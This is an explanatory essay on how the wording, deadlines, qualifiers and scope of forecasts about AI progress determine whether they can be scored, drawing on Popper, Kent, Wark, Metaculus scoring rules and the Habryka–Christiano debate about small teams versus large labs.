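# How the wording and scope of forecasts about AI development determine whether they can be judged

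## What a forecast needs before anyone can judge it

People who build, fund, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) constantly make forecasts about it. Many of these forecasts concern whether progress will come from small teams, large companies, a few gifted researchers, or AI systems themselves. Some forecasts turn out to be right or wrong, but many can't be judged because nobody can name an outcome that would settle them.

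Before anyone can judge a forecast, it needs a test, fixed beforehand, that it could fail. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, compares the claims "An AI system will never beat a human at Go" and "AIs can never reason", and remarks that people with confident opinions tend to prefer the vaguer kind because somebody could refute the other. The Go claim can be tested because the game has rules and an end, and a program's win is a public event. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, settled the question in 2016 by beating the champion Lee Sedol. The claim about reasoning doesn't specify any result that would refute it. If a program proves a theorem, the speaker can answer that this was only pattern-matching, and can give the same answer next year about something harder.

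A forecast is a statement about the future, or about how likely some future event is. Resolution is the judgment that the forecast was met, that it failed, or that its outcome can't be determined. Resolution criteria are the written test for making that judgment, including a source and a date. A forecast is falsifiable if it rules out at least one outcome that somebody could observe by a stated time.

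The idea of falsifiability comes from Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher who wanted to distinguish science from other kinds of explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* retells his favourite contrast, between Einstein's physics and Freud's psychoanalysis. In 1919 Arthur Eddington measured how far starlight shifts as it passes the sun. Einstein's and Newton's theories predicted different amounts, so the measurement would contradict at least one of them. Psychoanalysis could not be contradicted this way, because it could explain opposite actions. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dives in to save a child, a Freudian can explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation.

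Some forecasts are worded so that no outcome could prove them wrong. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) describes a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, says nobody can know when, and takes credit every time the market drops.

### What a deadline does

Popper noticed that evidence can settle some statements in only one direction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Unicorns exist." A single unicorn would prove it, but failing to find one doesn't refute it, because one could exist somewhere else. A single black swan would refute "All swans are white," but no number of white swans could prove it.

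The forecast "A small team will one day build human-level AI" can be proved true but never proved false. If no team has done it by 2040, or by 2140, the forecaster can ask for more time. The opposite forecast, "No small team ever will", would be refuted by one success, but no number of failures could establish it. So when an optimist and a sceptic argue in these words, only the optimist can ever be proved right, whatever the merits of their views. The real dispute about small teams has further ambiguities.

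Adding a date makes it possible to judge both sentences. If the forecast is "A small team will build human-level AI by 31 December 2035", somebody can go through a finite list of candidates the next day and check whether any team has succeeded, provided everyone has agreed what "small team" and "human-level" mean. The negative version can be settled on the same day. The date is easy to forget. Another of Carlini's examples of a refutable claim is that an AI system will be able to pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley, but without a date nobody can refute it, because such a system could always come later. In his questionnaire, he does set a time frame. He asks for predictions a few years ahead and e-mails participants each January from 2026 to 2030 to show them how they are doing.

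Even when a question about whether something will happen has a deadline, it can resolve yes on any day before then but can resolve no only once the deadline arrives. A forecast that something will happen by a certain date therefore hasn't failed just because it hasn't come true halfway through its term. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, uses the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. A forecaster could exploit the difference in timing by answering close to 100% early on, when only a yes is possible, and lowering the number later. Metaculus prevents this by averaging scores over the whole planned life of a question and counting the days after an early resolution as zero.

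### Scoring a probability

Careful forecasters give probabilities, and a single outcome cannot refute a probability other than 0% or 100%. Somebody who gives an event an 8% chance expects such events to happen about one time in twelve. Popper found the same difficulty even with repeated coin tosses, which provide more evidence than a single event. No finite run of heads strictly contradicts the hypothesis that a coin is fair. A scientist who rejects the hypothesis after a very long run has decided to treat extreme improbability as impossibility.

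A bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly six-problem contest for school pupils, shows what people can do instead. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022), an AI safety researcher, recorded his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about dangerous AI for decades. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be capable of a gold medal by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave 16%. AI systems reached gold that year, and a prediction market on the question resolved to yes with Christiano's agreement. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky deserves more credit because he gave it a higher probability. A scoring rule, which turns a probability and an outcome into a number, determines how much more.

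The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) writes it as (Y − q)², where Y is the outcome and q is the probability. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

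The logarithmic score depends only on the probability q that the forecaster gave to what happened. As a penalty in bits, it is −log₂(q), so giving the true outcome 50% brings a penalty of one bit, and giving it 25% brings a penalty of two. An AI did win the gold medal, so Christiano's penalty for his 8% forecast was 3.64 bits and Yudkowsky's for his 16% was 2.64. The difference is exactly one bit, the credit Christiano had promised in advance. If no AI had won it, the penalties would have been 0.12 and 0.25, and Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit on Yudkowsky.

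Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they sincerely believe. The logarithmic rule and the Brier score are both proper. A simpler rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the right answer, is not. Metaculus illustrates this with a die. If you believe the chance that the next roll will be a six is about 17%, under the simpler rule you average 0.72 by reporting that belief and 0.80 by reporting 5%. The Brier and logarithmic rules differ mainly in how they treat overconfidence. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and is infinite when a forecaster gives 0% to something that happens.

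The scoring rule protects against exaggeration only on average. Suppose you believe an event is 80% likely. On Metaculus' scale, where higher is better, reporting 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't, while reporting 99% scores +99 or −564. If 80% is right, the exaggerated forecast scores better four times in five, so anyone who checks only one question will probably think the exaggerator is the better forecaster. Metaculus itself calls scores on individual questions not very informative, and Christiano wanted a larger portfolio of bets for much the same reason.

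### What counts as a record

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* sets four conditions. The forecaster must register the forecasts beforehand. The forecasts must be unambiguous enough that people agree on whether the event happened. They need probabilities or other numbers so that others can check calibration (whether things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time). There must also be enough of them to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

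The post attacked Yudkowsky, who had mocked Metaculus forecasters for changing their minds late and predictably. He had also said that events had supported his views more than those of the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a 2008 debate about whether one small AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed a great record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied".

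The comments on the 2008 debate are a fair argument for the second condition. Zack Davis pointed out that Hanson had expected AIs to use Cyc, a hand-built store of facts, well before they could use ordinary human writing, but large language models could use ordinary writing first. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had been right on some points but thought nine people taking over the world looked even less likely than in 2008, now that AI projects cost billions. Both points seem sound, but there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other, and Davis himself warned that judging afterwards whose worldview made events less surprising is too subjective to count as a track record.

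Yudkowsky then gave his own example. In April 2022 he had asked what the Metaculus forecast for a weak form of general AI would look like in three more years. A month later the date moved sharply closer again, and he claimed this as a successful advance prediction. Eli Tyre replied that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, though more likely everyone would have forgotten it. A commenter called artifex thought the prediction was too easy to earn credit anyway, since most forecasters would have expected the date to shift by five years at some point within three years. The forecast date on Metaculus' separate question about general AI did move that far in both directions, from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 that September, then to 2038 some months later.

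One commenter, adamShimi, objected that a person can hold a view with real content that can't honestly be reduced to a number on a website. Jotto999 replied that a very uncertain forecaster should give a wide range, which seems right for most questions about dates.

Forecasts of rare events are even harder to judge. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* describes a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. A forecaster who always answers 0% will have a better record than one who correctly answers 2% until a catastrophe happens, and the chance of twenty years without one is about two in three. Twenty yearly forecasts are therefore too few to judge forecasters on events this rare, and forecasts about AI are often about large, rare changes.

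### Three kinds of claim about who drives progress

In the comments on the same post, Christiano had a long exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. Three kinds of claims came up within a few paragraphs, and they recur throughout the wider argument about AI progress.

Some claims are about whether small groups or large organisations will lead. Habryka expected teams of about ten people to keep pushing the frontier, while Christiano expected giant projects to take over. Other claims are about how much individual researchers matter. Habryka had gathered from people at OpenAI that contributions there were "very heavy-tailed", meaning that a few people account for much of the result. The rest are about AI systems doing part or all of the research themselves. Habryka and Christiano touched on this when they discussed what would happen if Codex, OpenAI's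 programming model, made a team three times as productive.

As stated, none of these claims met the conditions in Jotto999's post. Christiano said the discussion was fairly unproductive unless people predicted something about the world. Habryka agreed and said he would look for good operationalizations, meaning measurable stand-ins for the loosely worded claims.

### Unresolvable forecasts and pointless ones

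A forecaster who follows this advice can still make two opposite mistakes, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* has examples of both.

Some forecasts never resolve because their central concept is too loosely defined. The forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five different operational definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Whether "AI will go well" depends on whether the outcome is compared with human extinction or with everything humanity might have achieved. Other forecasts, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve too late to be useful. Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into a similar problem when they looked for more bets. Christiano was willing to bet on whether the world economy would double within four years before the world ends, but he found it unsatisfying that Yudkowsky could collect only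 when the end was near.

Some forecasts have clear outcomes but concern things few people care about. One question in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress was how many papers on language processing would appear on the preprint server arXiv between January 2021 and January 2030. Anyone can count the papers, and the total might add a little to a general picture of the field, but it is hard to think of a decision that would depend on it. Questions closer to real decisions, such as whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, tend to be harder to word clearly, so making a question more relevant can make it less clear, and vice versa.

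The Metaculus question about weak general AI required a single system that could both do language tasks and play games. David Johnston, who forecast on it, explained under Jotto999's post that he mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to combine them, which had little to do with what AI could do. When DeepMind did so with Gato in 2022, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026.

The Olympiad bet has some of this trouble too. Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's abilities, from 30% to perhaps 50%, so he expected to learn something from the result. But he also called the bet mostly a test of a hunch about a field he had never worked in. He thought it had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, or on whether progress is continuous in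 areas that many people work on, since theorem proving had attracted little investment. After the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that earlier models had already shown the potential for this result. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before the contest, had solved one medium-difficulty problem when allowed four attempts and earned substantial partial credit on two more.

Christiano was more confident that the hardest Olympiad problems were very hard for machines. He separately gave a 4% chance that a machine would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picks problem 6. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that the models that won gold in 2025 all failed problem 6. He lost a clearly worded bet about medals even though the belief behind it held up that year.

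## Reading the qualifiers: may, likely, essentially, if the trend holds

Christiano and Yudkowsky could score their Olympiad bet because each had written down a number and a date. Most public forecasts about AI instead use qualifiers, which are words or clauses that weaken, condition or blur a claim, such as "may", "likely", "in a few years" or "if the trend holds". Depending on the qualifier, a forecast may be almost as easy to test as it would be without it, or impossible to test.

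The claim "By the end of 2027, an AI system will complete programming tasks that take a skilled person a week" has no qualifiers. It is wrong if no system has done so by then. The table adds one qualifier at a time.

| Type of qualifier | The claim with it added | What would still count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | An AI system *may* complete such tasks | Proof that it could never have happened |
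| Probability | An AI system will *likely* complete them | No single outcome, though a miss costs points |
| Approximator | Tasks that take *about* a week | A shortfall larger than "about" allows, which nobody has fixed |
| Soft date | *As early as* 2027 | Arrival before 2027, but no amount of delay |
| Condition | *If the trend holds*, it will complete them | The trend holds and no system completes them |
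| Aim | *Our goal is* a system that completes them | Evidence that nobody was trying |

### "May" and "could"

Sherman Kent argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that "possible" and its stand-ins "may", "might" and "could" should not express any odds. Kent was a Yale historian who helped run the office that wrote the US government's main intelligence forecasts. He gives the example of a ten-horse race, in which it is possible for any horse to win, even one with three legs. "Possible" excludes only certainty and impossibility, so a forecaster who says that AI "may" do something can almost never be wrong.

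Kent still thought "possible" had an honest use. When an event matters a great deal but nobody has the evidence to put odds on it, analysts can use the word to alert readers to plan for it. He wanted them to save it for such cases, because readers who met it on every page would stop noticing it.

"Could" has a second meaning, which Kent mentions in a footnote. "The Soviets could develop such a radar" may mean only that they are able to. Claims about AI are often ambiguous in the same way. "AI could replace most programmers" might mean that today's systems already have the skill, which people can test now. It might also mean that there is some chance of replacement one day, and no one can refute that.

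### What people hear in a probability word

In March 1951 Kent's office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the man because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

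No attack came. The board members had all approved the same sentence, but if each had written down a number, their Brier scores would have been 0.04 for the one who meant 20%, 0.42 for Kent and 0.64 for the one who meant 80%.

Misreadings of this kind can affect decisions. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Among themselves they put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were good.

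Kent's response was a table of five grades. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin on either side. He never got his colleagues to adopt it formally. But the article printed after his tested whether people already shared such meanings. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, sent a questionnaire to intelligence offices and to policy staff at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and got replies from 240 analysts and 63 policy officers. For each of 41 expressions they chose a chance from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, or marked that no number fitted. Wark counted it as a consensus if at least 70% of them came within ten points of the most common answer. Sixteen expressions passed. These are some of the analysts' answers:

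| Expression | Most common answer | Share within ten points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| May | 50% | 73% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

So "likely" works fairly well, at least among people who write and read forecasts for a living. Forecasts that use it can also be shown to be wrong, given enough cases. If a forecaster calls ten unrelated events likely, meaning 70%, and only two happen, the forecaster was either very unlucky or wrong. If 70% was right, the chance of two or fewer happening was about one in 600.

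The 50% figure for "may" is unreliable because it mixes people who meant even odds with people who had no particular odds in mind. When somebody marked several neighbouring numbers, Wark recorded their average, so a person who thought that "possible" covered everything from 10% to 90% was recorded as answering 50%. Policy officers also tended to give lower numbers than analysts for the same words ("highly likely" was most often 80% to policy officers and 90% to analysts), which suggests that readers can take a forecast to be weaker than its writer intended. Wark ran the survey informally and warned that supervisors or office talk could have influenced the answers.

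Combined qualifiers are even harder to interpret than single ones. Kent pointed out that "we believe it likely", taken literally, means 75% of 75%, or about 56%, which hardly any writer intends. When Wark's analysts judged a sentence containing both "we believe" and "there is a possibility that", only 43% of them gave an answer within ten points of the most common one.

The Brier score, a squared error for which lower is better, shows how much a forecaster can gain from the vagueness of "may". Suppose somebody writes that AI "may" pass a certain exam by 2028. If it doesn't pass, the forecast scores 0.04 when "may" is read as 20% and 0.49 when it is read as 70%. If it does pass, the scores are 0.64 and 0.09. A forecaster who waits for the result and then picks the more favorable reading therefore scores either 0.04 or 0.09. A forecaster who commits to one probability beforehand can't guarantee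 a score better than 0.25, which comes from answering 50%.

Researchers have tried to score vague forecasts by inferring probabilities from their wording, a method that *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* describes. This makes a large body of old punditry usable, but the scorer chooses the probability, and the pundit can always say it was the wrong one.

### "About", "essentially" and "as early as"

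Words like "essentially" make the size of a claim unclear. When Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI might soon be writing "essentially all" code, he left it unclear whether 90% would count.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, makes both precise and vague claims. It put the leading American AI company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the real lead at zero to two months and conceded that the race was closer than predicted. The scenario also put Chinese models "about six months" behind the best American ones. In August 2026 the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) called this "basically right", based on a measured gap of about four months, which it thought might be an underestimate. That verdict is defensible, but four months would have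 been a miss if the scenario had said five to seven months. The word "about" let the group, which was grading its own forecast, decide afterwards how much error to allow.

One reader of the grading post was stricter. He gave a B− to B to the scenario's prediction that companies would "frequently" update their models, because the authors had never specified how often and he had pictured daily or weekly retraining.

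Vague dates make deadlines unclear too. "As early as 2027" sets no deadline, and readers disagree about what other phrases mean. In Wark's survey, two-thirds of people took "next year or so" to mean one to two years, and the rest took it to mean one to three. For "next few years", the most popular answers were two to five years (34%), two to four (30%) and two to three (19%). If a forecaster predicted in 2026 that something would happen in "the next few years", some readers would therefore consider it overdue in 2030 and others would not.

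Even a bare year can be ambiguous. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, said that 2027 was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, though his median had moved later by the time they published. He also said the whole team saw 2027 as close to the single most likely year for AI to take over nearly all human work. A most likely year can differ from a median. Somebody can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will more likely than not come after 2030. If it doesn't happen in 2027, that is only weak evidence against their forecast.

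### "If the trend holds"

A conditional forecast applies only if its condition comes true. In textbook logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false, so forecasters would get credit every time a condition failed. It is fairer to treat the forecast as void in that case, as a bookmaker refunds bets on a cancelled race. The forecaster then gets no credit even if the predicted event happens anyway.

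Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) makes a conditional forecast that many readers will have taken as unconditional. Its evidence comes from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic says that this length has been doubling about every four months and that its model Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. "If this trend holds", it says, tasks that take a person days could come into range in 2026, and in 2027 AI systems "could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks".

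The second half of the forecast follows from its condition by simple arithmetic. Doubling every four months means three doublings a year, so twelve hours in early 2026 becomes 96 hours by early 2027, which is more than two working weeks of 40 hours. The forecast as worded can therefore hardly fail. The open question is whether the trend will hold. Later in the essay, Anthropic describes a future in which the trend stalls and says it doesn't believe this is likely. If that means what Wark's analysts meant by "unlikely", Anthropic gives a stall a roughly 10% to 30% chance. That would be a real forecast, but readers have to work it out for themselves.

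The sentence also qualifies its claim twice, with "could be capable." A footnote explains that METR's main measure counts tasks that a system completes half the time, so a system "capable" of a week's work might fail in half its attempts. Unless someone builds longer tests, it may also be difficult to check in 2027 whether the trend held. Anthropic reports that METR put a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

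The AI Futures Project's forecasts depended on a condition that only some of its authors had in mind. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median dates for an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. In August the group announced that its forecasts would be "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible", with no government stepping in to slow AI down, for example. It admitted that it had been unclear about this before, because its supporting documents had implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns while some of the authors had assumed there would be none.

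The April dates can therefore be read in two ways. Suppose governments halt large training runs in 2027 and no Automated Coder exists by the end of 2028. If Kokotajlo's median allowed for slowdowns, this counts somewhat against it. If it assumed there would be none, the forecast no longer applies and we can't use it to assess his judgment.

The group added the condition because it considered a forecast of technical speed more informative than one that also guesses at politics. That seems right for readers who have their own views about politics, since they can combine the two. The conditional median gives a 50% chance by mid-2028. A reader who sees a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past that date can multiply 50% by the remaining 60% to get a 30% chance. Someone who repeats "mid-2028" without the condition presents that 30% chance as 50%.

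The condition is also hard to check. If any non-technical delay breaks it, it will always fail, because no industry moves as fast as it technically could, and none of the forecast's dates will apply. If some delays are allowed, the group hasn't said which. Few people would throw out a forecast because a company paused training for two weeks to fix its security, even though that is a slowdown for a non-technical reason.

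Forecasters sometimes state a condition they don't expect to hold. The post that graded *AI 2027* calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then said they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and with that correction their model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030. Quoting only the first range would attribute to them a forecast they had revised.

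### "Our goal is"

A target describes what somebody is trying to do. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company had an "internal goal" of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. He added that the company might not manage it. If OpenAI has no such system by then, it will have missed its goal, but Altman's statement will not have been false. The same applies to its target of an AI "research intern" by September 2026.

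The same article reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now thought AI would probably be able to code autonomously in the early 2030s. This is a forecast because it could prove too pessimistic, if AI reached that point in 2027, or too optimistic, if it still hadn't by 2040.

Targets carry some information, since a company that spends billions on a goal presumably thinks it has a chance. But managers often choose dates they expect to miss, because an ambitious date makes people hurry and impresses investors. An outsider can't tell whether the company gives its goal an 80% or a 20% chance without asking for its probability, and a company that won't give one has not made a forecast.

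### What hedging costs

Being unsure is a serious defence for hedging. Kent called his opponents "poets", and one of them told him that his definitions gave language "a bogus precision". They also argued that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully he wrote, and Kent admitted this. Friedman and colleagues quote Mark Lowenthal, who asks in a textbook on intelligence work what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that numbers would "imply more rigor than we intend".

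Lifland said in his interview that a vague scenario is more likely to come true than a detailed one, but he thought the detail was worth having even when any particular piece was improbable.

Numbers can express uncertainty as well as words can. A forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance admits to not knowing whether it will happen, and one who gives a range of 20% to 70% admits to knowing even less. Readers can't tell from "may" how much doubt the forecaster has. Writing "likely" instead of 70% doesn't make the judgment behind it any more rigorous.

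Lowenthal asked whether the difference between 60% and 70% means anything when both are guesses. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers rounded the forecasters' percentages to coarser scales that match how officials hedge, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. With two categories, roughly "we believe it will" and "we believe it won't", every forecast became 25% or 75%. Three categories stood for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven stood for the official list of probability words.

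| Scale after rounding | Average loss of accuracy, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven official probability words (2015) | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three categories | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two categories | 31.4% | 562.0% |

"Superforecasters" were the top 2% of performers each year. Their percentage losses look very large partly because their errors were small to begin with. A forecast of 2% for something that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0004, and rounding the forecast to 25% raises the error to 0.0625, 156 times as much. The median loss for superforecasters on the two-category scale was 142%, still far more than for other forecasters, so vague language does the most harm to the best forecasts.

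For ordinary forecasters, rounding to the seven official words reduces accuracy by less than 1%, so a small, agreed vocabulary does little harm. But that estimate depends on every reader taking each word to mean the middle of its range, and the answers Kent and Wark collected show that readers don't. The loss is probably larger outside an office with a shared list.

For forecasters outside the top group, rounding very high or very low probabilities to the middle of the outermost of seven equal categories slightly improved the typical score, because many of these people had been overconfident. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Precision of sets of forecasts*, one participant answered a criticism of rounding methods by saying that their value depends on the scoring rule. Friedman and colleagues had repeated their main test with a logarithmic rule. The superforecasters still lost accuracy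 from rounding at every level of probability, while the others gained more from having their extreme forecasts softened than they had under the original rule.

People in the study made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, which limits how far the results apply to long-range AI forecasts. Nobody has shown that forecasters can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance five years ahead. A forecaster who doubts their own precision can round to the nearest ten percentage points or give a range, and either is more informative than "may".

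## Settling how many cases a claim covers: the forecasts about small teams

In May 2022 Oliver Habryka guessed that 10-person teams would keep pushing the cutting edge of AI forward. Ten months later OpenAI published a list of almost 300 people who had worked on GPT-4, its newest model. People can still disagree about whether the list refutes his guess, because he didn't say how many cases he had in mind. The scope of a claim is whether it covers at least one case, most cases or all of them, and over what period.

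### Can, will continue to, most and only

Suppose a small team has ten people or fewer and everyone agrees on what counts as an advance. Forecasts about small teams can still differ greatly in what would refute them.

"A small team can push the frontier forward" is a claim about ability. One success proves it, but a lack of successes hardly counts against it, since perhaps no small team tried, or the ones that tried ran out of money. In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Habryka imagined attempting it with a handful of colleagues. Zack Davis replied that people outside machine learning would probably need more than two years of study to reach the frontier. He said he would feel silly claiming that he and seven people of similar skill could build a state-of-the-art compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) in two years.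 Habryka answered that he would try to hire people who knew the field, and that many of those who worked on GPT-3 had less than two years' experience in it. Neither could prove the other wrong, because nobody had assembled the team and let it try.

A long enough period without an advance by a small team would refute the forecast that "small teams will continue to push the frontier forward," but the forecast doesn't specify how long. If small teams had been making about one advance a year, at random times, the chance of a year with none would be about 37%, and the chance of three such years in a row about 5%. One year without an advance would therefore be weak evidence against the forecast, but three in a row would be strong evidence.

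The forecast "Most advances before 2030 will come from small teams" is about a share of all advances, so checking it requires a full list of them. If the list has 20 entries, small teams need at least 11, and the forecast fails once large teams have ten. But nobody knows beforehand how long the list will be, so early successes by large teams don't prove the forecast wrong.

"Only small teams will push the frontier forward" is the easiest forecast to refute, since a single advance by a large team is enough. Taken literally, it doesn't imply that a small team will succeed, because it would still be true if nobody made any advances.

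People rarely use any of these careful versions. They say "small teams drive progress" without specifying how many cases they mean. Linguists call such sentences generics, and a generic can be true despite exceptions. "Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't, and "mosquitoes carry malaria" is true even though the great majority of mosquitoes don't. Somebody who believes that small teams drive progress can therefore treat any number of advances by large companies as exceptions, and a sceptic can do the same with advances by small teams, so both will feel that events have confirmed their view.

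People arguing about the "great man" theory of history often confuse two claims in this way. One is that great men cause all or nearly all of the biggest changes, and the other is that they can cause big changes. Evidence that broad social forces caused many of the biggest changes refutes the first claim but not the second, which needs only one example. Alexander the Great is such an example, but he provides almost no support for the first claim.

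### What Habryka and Christiano disagreed about

The exchange began when Paul Christiano, assessing the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, said that giant projects were producing more and more of the important results. Habryka replied that he thought OpenAI had about 30 people when it released the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and maybe 60 when it released GPT-3 a year later. Those numbers didn't seem to him very far from the nine people Christiano had mentioned. He also guessed that nine well-chosen people out of the 30 could have progressed 80% as fast as the whole group.

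In the same comment, Habryka said that a few large teams were making the cutting-edge progress at the time, but that cutting-edge performance "can easily come from 5-10 person teams". These statements are compatible because the second is only about what small teams can do. He added that if the large teams stopped, to avoid racing each other, the danger from small teams would soon catch up. Nobody can test that forecast unless the large teams stop.

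Christiano replied with even lower headcounts. He estimated that far fewer than ten people worked on GPT-2 and probably fewer than ten on GPT-3, depending on how one counts infrastructure work. These figures didn't undercut his doubt that small teams would matter, because he was arguing about whether a small group could take over the world, and neither model came anywhere near that. By 2022 the leading projects had more than ten people. He thought it was already not very plausible that ten people could catch up, and rapidly becoming less so.

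Habryka then guessed that small teams would continue to push the cutting edge forward, citing past software projects in which they had beaten much larger ones. "Continue to" implies that small teams were already doing this. GPT-3 is an example from two years earlier if Christiano is right to count fewer than ten people on its team, but it wasn't the work of a 10-person team if everyone in Habryka's own figure of 60 counts.

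Habryka also thought a small team using AI tools to build AI could vastly outperform large teams that used such tools less cleverly, and that this was more likely than not to happen "eventually". That forecast has no date, so it can't be proven wrong. Christiano replied that a team made three times as productive by Codex sounded more like Hanson's picture of the future than Yudkowsky's, especially since companies were selling their tools to everyone. He asked Habryka for predictions about the next five years and listed several expectations of his own.

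Until Habryka specified the scope of his guess, he and Christiano could both turn out to be right. Suppose 10-person teams make one notable advance a year and large companies make thirty. Small teams would still be pushing the frontier forward, as Habryka expected, and giant projects would have taken over most of the work, as Christiano expected.

### The 290 names on the GPT-4 list

In March 2023 Davis returned to the thread with what he called possible counterevidence, a count of the names on OpenAI's contributors page for GPT-4. He had copied the page's text, removed the headings and job labels, deleted duplicate names and counted the rest with a short program. After correcting for one error, he got 290. He noted that some readers might want to exclude sections such as product management and legal.

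Habryka agreed that this was "definitely counterevidence", though he said his model had also predicted that huge teams would keep contributing. The table shows how the list affects each version of the claim if all 290 people count as one team.

| Version of the claim | What would refute it | Does the GPT-4 list refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| A small team can push the frontier forward | Proof that no small team could | No |
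| At least one small team will do so by a given date | Reaching the date without one | No |
| Small teams will continue to do so | A long period without any | No, though it is one more advance that they didn't make |
| Most advances will come from small teams | Large teams making at least half of them | No, since it is only one case |
| Only small teams will do so | One advance by a large team | Yes |
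| Small teams drive progress | Nothing that people have agreed on | No |

The list refutes only a version of the claim that Habryka never held, since he said in 2022 that large teams were making much of the progress. His defence is therefore fair, but the more advances by large teams his model allowed, the less his original guess ruled out.

He was also right to treat the list as evidence, because an observation can make a forecast less likely without contradicting it. Suppose one person expects small teams to build half of all new frontier models and another expects them to build one in ten. The first gives a 50% chance that the next model will come from a large team, and the second gives 90%. If it does, the odds shift towards the second person's forecast by a factor of 1.8. After five such models in a row, the factor is about 19, provided the cases are independent.

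Habryka hadn't said what share he expected, so nobody can work out how much GPT-4 should have changed his mind. He had broadly updated against his hypothesis over the past year or so, but still expected "lots of small groups" to be quite close to the cutting edge, perhaps less than 12 months behind. He also thought better coding tools had just begun to make it plausible that a well-organised team could "completely destroy large incumbents", and expected to see how this developed over the next year or so. The words "plausible" and "could" make that last forecast as hard to refute as the forecasts that used "may" in the previous section.

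### Yudkowsky's brain in a box

Christiano was really attacking an older forecast than Habryka's. Hanson's *What Core Argument?* (2008) summarised Yudkowsky as suggesting that somebody may soon design an AI that grows within roughly a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might first need some years to reach a critical point, and wrote the next day that his core argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years.

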